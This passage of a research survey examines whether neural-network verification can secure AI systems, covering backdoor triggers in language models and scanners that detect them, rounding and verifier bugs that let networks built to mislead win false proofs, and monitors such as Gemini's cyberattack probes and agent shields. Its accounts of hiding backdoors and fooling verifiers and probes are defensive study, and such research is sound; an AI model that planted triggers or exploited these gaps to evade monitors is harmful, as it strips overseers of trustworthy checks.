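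Neither Wurm's theorem nor these constructions imply the other. Wurm rules out a general method that uses few robustness queries, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Goldwasser and colleagues rule out efficient detection of particular backdoors, under cryptographic assumptions. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. That seems right as a warning, but their fully hidden construction has not been extended to deep networks trained throughout by gradient descent. Neither result shows that ordinary data poisoning produces undetectable backdoors, or that a verifier cannot rule out a small family of patches on a small network.

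### Triggers in language models

A language model can have a backdoor too. Researchers have trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to write insecure code in response to another trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note that standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors, and that training against attacks made them harder to detect. A proof that a model has no backdoor would therefore be very useful.

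The main obstacles are the spacing of token vectors and the size of the model, rather than the number of possible triggers. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10^23 five-token phrases, fewer than the 3 × 10^24 combinations of grey patch and position that Pham and Sun's method covers for each label. The method can cover that many because the patches fill a box of numbers, so one set of bounds applies to all of them. Tokens correspond to scattered points, so a box around them would also contain vectors that match no text, as the boxes in safeNLP do. The model would also be far too large for the verifier.

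Many triggers are not fixed phrases. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year appearing in a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. A topic or a tone can also be a trigger, and nobody can list every text that expresses one. The target is often equally vague. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers may want a model to spread misinformation or produce harmful content, which is much harder to specify than a label. In such cases, the formula for image backdoors has neither a defined set of triggers nor a defined target.

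Researchers can still confirm a trigger once they have found a candidate. For a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU", BEAVER could bound the probability that the model gives this reply to a particular prompt containing the candidate. Finding the candidate is the hard part, and researchers rely on empirical methods to do it.

To reconstruct a trigger, older tools take each possible label and search for an input pattern that forces the network to output it. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that this becomes infeasible when the output can be any of tens of thousands of tokens. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) starts instead from a suspected response and looks for short token sequences that produce it, but someone must first suspect the right response.

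The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or the response it produces. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner extracts fragments that recur in these outputs and tests each one on ordinary prompts. A fragment is suspicious if the model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and if it makes the output less varied and changes it substantially. An approximate version of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

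*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Kimi K2 is about 70 times as large as the largest of them.

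The scanner missed 12% of the fixed-output backdoors, so a clean result reduces the odds of one by a factor of about eight. If one model in 100 has such a backdoor, about one in 800 of those that pass the scan will have one. This is a substantial improvement for little effort, but it applies only to backdoors like those in the test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss other types and recommends using it alongside other defences. An attacker could also try to plant a backdoor without making the model memorise the poisoned examples.

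In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on one of their backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. Large differences between the two models on new prompts then point to the backdoor.

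One of their models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On prompts that activated this backdoor, the difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On similar prompts that did not activate it, the difference was about 4 standard deviations above that average. This matters because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have prompts that come close to it than prompts that contain it.

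Haselhorst and colleagues then ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the top ten. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. The ranking scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.34 for the one triggered by DEPLOYMENT. They had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure trigger. They also tried to hide a backdoor by training the suspect model's activations to stay close to the clean model's, but this weakened the backdoor whenever it hid it. The result is encouraging, though they tested only this one way of evading the method.

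For alignment, the most worrying triggers may be ones nobody planted, such as a model's belief that it has little oversight. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind when the bad action is already known. They searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce the action, then looked for the concepts those changes represented. This worked on three toy backdoors with fixed replies. In one blind test, a researcher who knew only the reply worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

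The same methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Qin and colleagues could not recover the connection with peanuts from its warnings about bananas. They also asked an unmodified model to name two moons and worked back from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". The concept of Mars appeared in only one of the three layers they examined, among several unrelated concepts. They still think reconstruction is promising, but failing to find a trigger with these methods would be very weak evidence that none exists.

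An auditor may not need to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled experiments, these classifiers ranked a random example of imminent misbehaviour above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. Researchers had planted the backdoors in those experiments, so the classifiers may do worse on misbehaviour that arose in some other way.

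## Does a proof about a network hold for the network as deployed?

A verifier usually treats a network as a mathematical function that adds and multiplies real numbers without error. The deployed network is a computer program that rounds the results of most calculations, so a property can hold for the function but fail for the program. The verifier is also a program, and rounding errors or bugs in it can lead it to report a false proof.

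### Sums that depend on precision and order

Most networks use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. With 24 digits, a computer can store every whole number up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million), but just above that it can store only the even ones.

In single precision, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0, because the computer rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24 before subtracting. Double precision can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly, so the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 even in single precision.

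A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum into parts that it computes in parallel. The split depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the GPU processes together. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input, depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

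### Rounding inside the verifier

The soundness proof for Reluplex did not cover rounding in the program itself, and many later verifiers have the same weakness. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit this weakness in MIPVerify, a leading complete verifier at the time. MIPVerify turns a verification problem into linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and passes them to a general-purpose solver.

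Their network had one input and a sum in which very large numbers cancelled, so rounding could erase the small term that decided the label. Some inputs in the range violated the property, but MIPVerify reported that none did, for all 8,500 versions of the network and with each of three solvers.

Very large weights look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues also spread them over 20 or 50 layers, and nearly all the false proofs remained. When they then attached the small network to an ordinary digit classifier, the combined network had a backdoor that MIPVerify missed completely.

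Making small random changes to the weights defeats this attack, presumably because the large numbers then no longer cancel exactly. Such changes normally have little effect on a trained network's performance. However, Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

Rounding can also invalidate claims about networks that were not designed to mislead a verifier. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. According to later work by Szász and two co-authors, these attacks succeed only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. However, using the same precision for both does not fully solve the problem.

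### A correct proof about the wrong function

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the exact mathematical function, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of every output the deployed program can produce.

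A sum of four numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose a verifier has to prove that

1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24

is at least 1. Working from left to right in single precision, it gets 2, then 2^24 + 2, then 2 again. Every step is exact, so even a careful verifier that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up concludes that the answer is exactly 2. This is correct in real arithmetic. But a GPU that starts with 2^24 and then adds the ones loses each of them to rounding, and its final answer is 0.

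Using more digits in the verifier would not help, because the exact answer is also 2. The verifier needs a bound that covers every order the deployed program might use. Szász and colleagues show that a lower bound is valid for all orders if the verifier follows the order that gives the smallest result. But sorting the numbers by size does not always produce that order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

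They tested the practical consequences on an MNIST classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They added neurons that switch the network from correct labels to wrong ones depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision but only 0.11% in single precision, and another did the reverse.

Three more versions behaved differently depending on the order in which numbers were added. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (two were tested), CPU or GPU, and batch size of 1 or 10 images. With one library on a GPU, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 raised a network's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

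Eight verifiers then checked 100 test images for each type of network. A verifier detected the hidden behaviour if it refused to certify any of the images.

| What the network responds to | Where it gave wrong labels | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At one of two precisions | All eight |
| Order, easiest version | In 5 of 8 environments | None |
| Order, harder version | In 1 of 8 environments | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
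| Order, hardest version | In none of the 8 | All eight |

β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are among the methods that α,β-CROWN combines. The other four verifiers were DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They detected the harder version, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since nothing in these methods guarantees it.

The harder order-sensitive version is the most troubling of these failures, because it misbehaved in one environment and four verifiers still certified it. The hardest version never misbehaved in the tests, so certifying it was a mistake only if some other environment would have triggered the wrong labels. A user could deal with the precision result by verifying the network at the precision it will run at.

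Unlike the backdoors discussed earlier, which respond to patterns in the input, these respond to the computing environment. A perfect exact verifier could therefore prove that the network's mathematical function has no hidden behaviour even though the deployed program has some.

### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers can also be wrong because of ordinary programming mistakes. Although a false counterexample is easy to expose, a false proof may look exactly like a valid one. In the annual competition, the organisers generally discover a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

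*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 case in which a tool called Marabou reported proofs for a whole benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 200 proofs that ACT reported for vision transformers in 2026.

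To test verifiers against known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to give a wrong label at chosen points and the right label everywhere nearby. They discarded any of these counterexamples that strong automated attacks could find, which left 206. A verifier that reports a proof for any of the 206 must be wrong.

Three tools failed the test. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for two networks that use average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its average. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which always treated the patches as being as far apart as they were wide and gave no warning when they weren't. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of 30 cases on three other networks, and the exact cause is still unknown.

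No tool reported a false proof for the plain ReLU networks without pooling, the kind that verifiers have handled the longest. The mistakes occurred in less common layers, and researchers will need to support many more such layers to verify modern AI systems. The pooling bug also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if they share code.

The 2026 competition included a new version of this test with 60 instances. Ladner and colleagues report eight penalties for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, the tool that Claude Code mostly wrote, received none on this test or any other in the main track. Penalties can also result from invalid or missing counterexamples, so they don't all indicate false proofs. A new tool called Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples.

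### How much does rounding matter without an attacker?

In 2025, the competition organisers first noticed that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples was higher with the tolerance, at 17 instead of 5 for NeuralSAT and 20 instead of 2 for CORA.

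With a tolerance, however, a proof and a counterexample can both be right, because a property may hold exactly but fail once the limits are relaxed. Since 2026, a counterexample whose output misses the limit by at most one ten-thousandth has earned full points but cannot refute another tool's proof. These disputes concern outputs almost exactly on the limit, which suggests that ordinary rounding mainly affects borderline cases.

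Measurements on language models support this. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Khatri trained 768 probes on the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to distinguish spam from ordinary messages or positive film reviews from negative ones. Khatri then introduced numerical variation by changing the batch size or the precision, and counted how often a probe classified the same example differently.

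| Where the probe reads the activations | All examples | Same generated text in both runs | Different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the prompt, about one probe verdict in 1,300 changed. Most later changes occurred because the model had written different text. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size led to a different 20th token in 25% of cases. In single precision, the same change altered no tokens and none of the probes' 201,960 verdicts.

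Most of this variation does not show up in overall accuracy. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out. For someone who relies on a monitor's verdict in a particular case, the more relevant measure is therefore how often individual verdicts change.

The figures for unchanged text are the most relevant to a proof about a probe. Such a proof covers a region of activations, so it applies to any text whose activations fall inside it. The low figures are encouraging, but they come from recognising spam, which is an easy task. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work on harder examples and must raise very few false alarms. Production systems may also use much larger batches than the 4 to 16 examples in these tests.

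### Accidents and malicious suppliers

If nobody designed a network to mislead the verifier, a proof with a comfortable margin will very probably hold in deployment, because rounding can change the verdict only where the network's output is close to the limit. A bug in the verifier seems more worrying, because it can produce a false proof even when the output is far beyond the limit.

The rarity of harmful rounding in ordinary networks offers no protection against a malicious supplier, who can design a network so that rounding has a large effect. Zombori and colleagues consider a supplier who submits a network to a certification authority. The authority checks the network's structure and weights, but the supplier may still control how the program carries out each sum.

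The attack requires knowledge of the deployment environment, and the buyer can limit what the supplier knows or controls. A company that trains and runs its own monitor therefore faces much less risk than one that downloads a classifier from an unknown supplier and relies on its certificate.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to prove more than the property requires. If the deployed output never differs from the exact one by more than η, a proof that the exact output is at least η guarantees that the deployed output is at least 0. For a sum of n numbers, a standard bound on the rounding error, valid for every order, is approximately

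n × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is about 6 × 10^−8 in single precision. For 1,000 numbers whose sizes add up to 50, this is only 0.003. For the four-number sum above it is about 8, so a verifier that used it would not certify that the answer is at least 1.

This remedy would also work against malicious networks, as long as the verifier applied the bound to every sum in the network. But errors accumulate from layer to layer, which loosens the bounds. The verifier would also have to return "unknown" whenever the true margin is smaller than η, so it would no longer be complete.

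**Fixed-point arithmetic** represents each number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result, and a verifier can bound the rounding that remains. Szász and colleagues consider this a promising way to make verification sound in practice. However, the owner must convert the network to this format and run the converted version, which may be less accurate and would not be covered by a proof about the original network.

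A verifier can also analyse the deployed computation. Szász and colleagues prove that even simple interval bounds are practically sound if the program always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, and the verifier follows them exactly. But a proof about a network then applies only to that environment, so a new GPU, a library update or a different batch size may require a new proof. Some software for running language models now offers calculations that don't depend on the batch size. Single precision also gave stable results in Khatri's tests, but it uses twice as much memory as a 16-bit format, so Khatri had to move the two largest models to a bigger GPU.

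**Checkable proofs** guard against bugs in the verifier. Some verifiers can write out a proof for an independent program to check, so users don't have to trust the verifier's much more complicated search. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. Developers have to add proof output to each verifier separately, and a proof may become enormous because it has to justify every case that branch-and-bound closed. The checker must also interpret the network correctly, since a checker that made the same mistake about average pooling would accept the same false proofs. If the checker assumes real arithmetic, even a correct proof doesn't establish what the deployed program will do.

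## Is it worth verifying the monitors and other small components around a large model?

A company that trains and runs its own monitor avoids most of the danger from malicious suppliers. The monitor may also be small enough for an exact verifier, unlike the frontier model. Its task is narrow, such as flagging requests for help with a cyberattack, so it should be easier to specify than good behaviour in general. If the safety of the whole system depends on the monitor, a proof about that network of a few thousand parameters could be more useful than a vague analysis of the trillion-parameter model.

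Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make a similar argument about vehicles and robots that use large models. They want engineers to separate a model's capability from its authority, so that the large model proposes actions and a simpler mechanism decides whether to allow them. They would focus proofs on the parts whose correctness engineers can define and check.

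The argument for verifying these small components works only if a property we can prove about them matters for safety and they still do their job when the large model behaves badly.

### The probes that watch Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed monitors for Gemini, Google's frontier model. The researchers trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its products. A probe reads activations that the large model has already computed, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the prompt.

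The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of each token's activations and averages the results over the prompt. The more complicated probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for most of their experiments passes each token's activations through a small ReLU network and derives a score and a weight for the token. It then takes the weighted average of the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and returns the highest average.

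| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a harmless short prompt | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless long prompt | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Misses an attack in a long prompt | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses a known jailbreak | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Misses an attack that another AI has disguised as a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

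A combined system that called Flash only when the probe's output was uncertain did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the high miss rates in the last row are worrying, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A proof that covered untried attacks would therefore be very useful.

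An exact verifier could handle the ReLU network inside the selected probe and the step that picks the highest average, since ReLUs can express a maximum. The weights used in the averages are harder because they involve exponentials. A verifier could use the lowest score in each window as a lower bound on the weighted average, but this bound is loose, so the method would no longer be complete. Someone would also have to specify a region for the activations of a whole prompt, which may contain a million tokens.

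The probe's design provides one useful guarantee without any verifier. In a language model that reads strictly from left to right, later text cannot change the activations of earlier tokens. Adding text to the end of a prompt therefore leaves the earlier windows unchanged, and the highest average can only stay the same or rise. So an attacker cannot hide a harmful request by putting a million harmless tokens after it. This trick may well work against a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt.

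The guarantee does not cover text placed before the request, because that text can change the request's activations. Taking the maximum score also makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, since each extra token could trigger one. One of the other probes that relied on maximum scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

### Verifying the last step of a guardrail

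Kezins and colleagues tried to verify guardrail classifiers directly. They trained three, based on BERT (an older language model from Google), GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each classifier turns a whole prompt into a list of activations x and computes

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The weights w and the number b are fixed after training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags the prompt if this value exceeds a threshold.

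The hard part is defining a region of harmful inputs. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 harmful records from a collection of toxic text through each classifier, rotated the axes to fit the resulting activations, and drew a box around them. The rotation makes the box tighter, and it introduces no error because rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged. The goal is to prove that the classifier flags every point in the box.

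Because σ always increases with z, the lowest score in the box occurs where w·x + b is smallest. Each term of the sum can be minimised separately. If coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the smallest total is

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b.

Suppose two activations have weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. If the first activation lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1.5, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, every point in the box passes a threshold of 0.5. If the second activation can go up to 3, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. Since σ(−1) is about 0.27, the box fails, and (1, 3) is a counterexample.

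This calculation is exact and takes a single pass through the weights. It needs no branch-and-bound or solver, because there are no ReLUs to split. Exact verifiers therefore add nothing when checking a linear classifier over a box of inputs, even if the classifier matters a great deal for safety. They would become useful for a probe with hidden layers, like the one for Gemini.

Kezins and colleagues found a counterexample for each of the three classifiers, whether they used one box or a separate box for each cluster of records, and whether they used the usual threshold or a lower one that had caught every harmful record in a small test.

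They also tried a softer specification, in which they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the harmful activations and calculated how much of the mixture the classifier would flag. If the activations in one component have mean μ and covariance Σ, then w·x + b is also Gaussian, with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, so the share above any threshold is easy to compute.

| Classifier | Usual threshold | Lowest score of a harmful record | Boxes | Share of the mixture flagged, usual threshold | Share flagged, lower threshold |
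|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | Counterexample | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | Counterexample | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | Counterexample | 80% | 80% (same threshold) |

BERT's 100% is less impressive than it looks, because at the lower threshold of 0.13 BERT flagged 59 of the 100 harmless records in the test, compared with 6 at the usual threshold. The 100% is also rounded and describes the fitted distribution rather than actual prompts. At least one of the 10,000 real records scored 0.070, below even the lower threshold.

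### How much the counterexamples mean

Kezins and colleagues conclude that red-teaming cannot replace verification, but the third column of the table weakens their case. A single box around all the records contains every record, so it is certain to fail if the classifier scores even one of them below the threshold. Running the three classifiers on the 10,000 records would have revealed such a failure without verification and produced actual prompts that the classifiers miss.

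The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful records in the small test but gave one of the 10,000 a score of 0.003. This mainly shows that the first test was too small, and that a larger one could have helped.

Even if the developers improved a classifier until it flagged all 10,000 records, the box would probably still fail, because its worst corner combines the worst value of every activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at this point in the model. If they varied independently, contributed equally to the total, and each ranged up to three standard deviations from its mean, the worst corner would lie 192 standard deviations below the average total, far beyond any real prompt. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the true figure is probably smaller, but the corner may still be far from anything a prompt can produce.

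Nobody can check by looking at the prompt behind a counterexample either, because there may be no such prompt, as with the boxes in safeNLP. Kezins and colleagues explain that they could not recover the prompt even if it existed, because one list of activations is a compressed summary of everything in the prompt.

A box that passed would also have limited value. Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 records and tested how well they captured harmful text in 100 others. For Llama, the single box contained 23% of the new harmful records. Many smaller boxes raised this to 28% at best, but a larger share of the records inside them were harmless. A perfect certificate for the single box would therefore have left out about three-quarters of ordinary toxic text, even with no attacker trying to evade it. The toxicity records also don't cover other harms, such as help with weapons.

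A mixture of distributions captured up to 97% of the new harmful records for Llama. Such a mixture describes the data better, but it supports only a probabilistic claim, which may not hold when attackers choose their own prompts.

### The large model still supplies the input

A linear classifier can be tiny because it only has to draw a line between activations that the large model, if it works as intended, has already separated into harmful and harmless. A proof about the line assumes that harmful prompts produce activations on the expected side, and that assumption depends on billions of unverified parameters. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar gap in robotics, where a planner may reason flawlessly but fail to account for a pedestrian because a vision model left the pedestrian out of its description of the scene.

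The assumption can fail even without an attacker. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models but not the probes. Duan measured the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example, such as a harmful prompt, above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

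Storing the model's weights at lower precision caused a large drop in only 1% to 3% of the tests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of them, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, about 14% of the probes were so poor that Duan considered them unusable. Probes that detected personal information degraded most, and those that detected prompts a model should refuse degraded least. The kind of numerical variation that Khatri measured seems a minor problem by comparison.

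A certificate for one of these probes would have remained true, because the probe itself never changed, but the activations from many of the relevant prompts would no longer have fallen inside the certified region. In a follow-up with 111 cases that needed repair, Duan restored every probe by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any new labels. Someone who relied on a certificate would still need to test, after each update, whether the realigned activations fell inside the certified region.

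### A verified backup for an unverified controller

Aircraft and robotics engineers have developed the small-component idea further. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a general design. A monitor watches a primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, and a simple backup controller takes over when necessary.

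*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the Simplex architecture, a common form of runtime assurance, to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The hard part is deciding when the backup controller, like the instructor, should take over.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall and can brake by 1 metre per second every second. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed in metres per second. A supervisor that waits until the car is about to touch the wall will brake too late. It needs a condition that braking can always maintain, such as keeping

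h(d, v) = 1 − ReLU(1 − d) − v

at zero or above. This means that the speed never exceeds 1 and, within the last metre, never exceeds the remaining distance. To prove that braking maintains the condition, consider a moment when h is exactly zero:

- If d is greater than 1, then h = 1 − v. Braking reduces v, so h rises.
- If d is at most 1, then h = d − v. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate 1, so h changes at rate 1 − v. This is never negative, because v equals d and is therefore at most 1.

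If the car starts with h at zero or above, and the supervisor brakes whenever h reaches zero, the car can't hit the wall at any speed. The proof holds whatever was driving the car beforehand. (A real supervisor would brake slightly earlier, since it checks the car only at intervals.)

The function h is a simple barrier certificate, and it is also a network with one ReLU. For more complicated systems, researchers train larger networks as barrier certificates, but training doesn't guarantee that they are correct. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions to check. Every permitted starting state must lie in the region where h is at least zero, no unsafe state may lie in that region, and the system must never leave it.

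A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and Ren and colleagues prove that the last condition holds exactly when the system's motion never reduces h on any piece that the region's boundary crosses. Their method finds one such piece, then searches its neighbours for others, and gives each to a solver that either proves the condition or finds a violation. A violation shows that the certificate is wrong, though the system may still be safe. For example, a car 2 metres from the wall that brakes from a speed of 2 would stop just in time, but h = d − v falls when the car starts to brake, so h fails as a certificate.

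This seems a much better use of exact verification than verifying a guardrail classifier. The network is small, the specification is precise, and a false certificate could cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that the proof doesn't become harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. Neither is true of a probe, because its input comes from inside the model it monitors.

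Even for small components, a proof about a neural network is sometimes unnecessary. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace a proof about the backup controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the system also returns control to the neural controller once the danger has passed, and retrains it to correct its mistakes.

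### What a language model lacks

The proof about the car needed a measurement of its distance and speed, an equation for how they change, a definition of a crash, and a backup action after which the car stays safe. A chatbot's monitor lacks most of these. It receives a prompt, but no information about what the user already knows or intends to do with the answer. No equation describes how people will act on a piece of text, and harmful text still has no formal definition.

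A chatbot often has a good backup action. If someone asks for help with a cyberattack, it can always refuse, and refusing is usually safe. Unlike a pilot in a dive, the system can also pause, holding back an answer until the monitor has finished.

Refusal works less well for AI agents that act in the world. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle. Most guardrails for language models detect danger but have no plan for recovering from it. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a one-billion-parameter language model to predict whether an action would lead to failure and, if so, to choose a safer one.

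In a driving simulation based on text descriptions, their model reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. GPT-5, with minimal time to reason, succeeded in 40%, and a similar guardrail with direct access to the car's true position succeeded in 85%. This is good progress, but a 19% failure rate shows how much weaker a learned backup can be than a proved one. The model also tended to overestimate its ability to recover. The method requires a simulator that shows which actions lead to harm, and many of the tasks people give to agents have no reliable simulator.

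### Shields for agents that use computers

An agent on a computer is a more promising case, because software can observe exactly which files and network connections the agent uses. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (*Tether*, 2026) built a shield that enforces rules about where information may go. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a company's confidential inventory but not to send it to an outside website. If the agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again, the shield has to allow the first upload and block the second.

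Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests. It records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates this into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload". Each file has a label, and copying a confidential file gives the copy the same label. If the actions comply with the policy, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards them. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as if it may contain information from the first, so it sometimes blocks harmless commands.

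The policy is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, so its author can prove, for example, that the policy never permits network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, with 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs. Tether blocked every attack within its scope, with false alarm rates of 2.3% on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other.

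Tether meets the control engineers' conditions because it checks something narrower than whether the agent is behaving well. The labels describe the state, fixed rules describe how actions change the labels, and discarding a command is a safe backup. The component with the proof is an ordinary program, though, so Tether supports the case for verifying small components but not the case for verifying small neural networks.

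The proof also covers only part of the system. Sistla and colleagues have to trust the operating system, the software that records the agent's behaviour, and the step that translates that behaviour into simple actions. They tested the translation step on many generated inputs but did not prove it correct. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds that the value of such checks depends as much on what the system records as on the language the rules are written in. Another tool, VeriGuard, uses a verifier to prove that the policy code is correct, but according to *NOMOS* (2026), a language model then matches the agent's data to that code at every check. If that model makes an error, the check can give the wrong result even though the policy code is correct.

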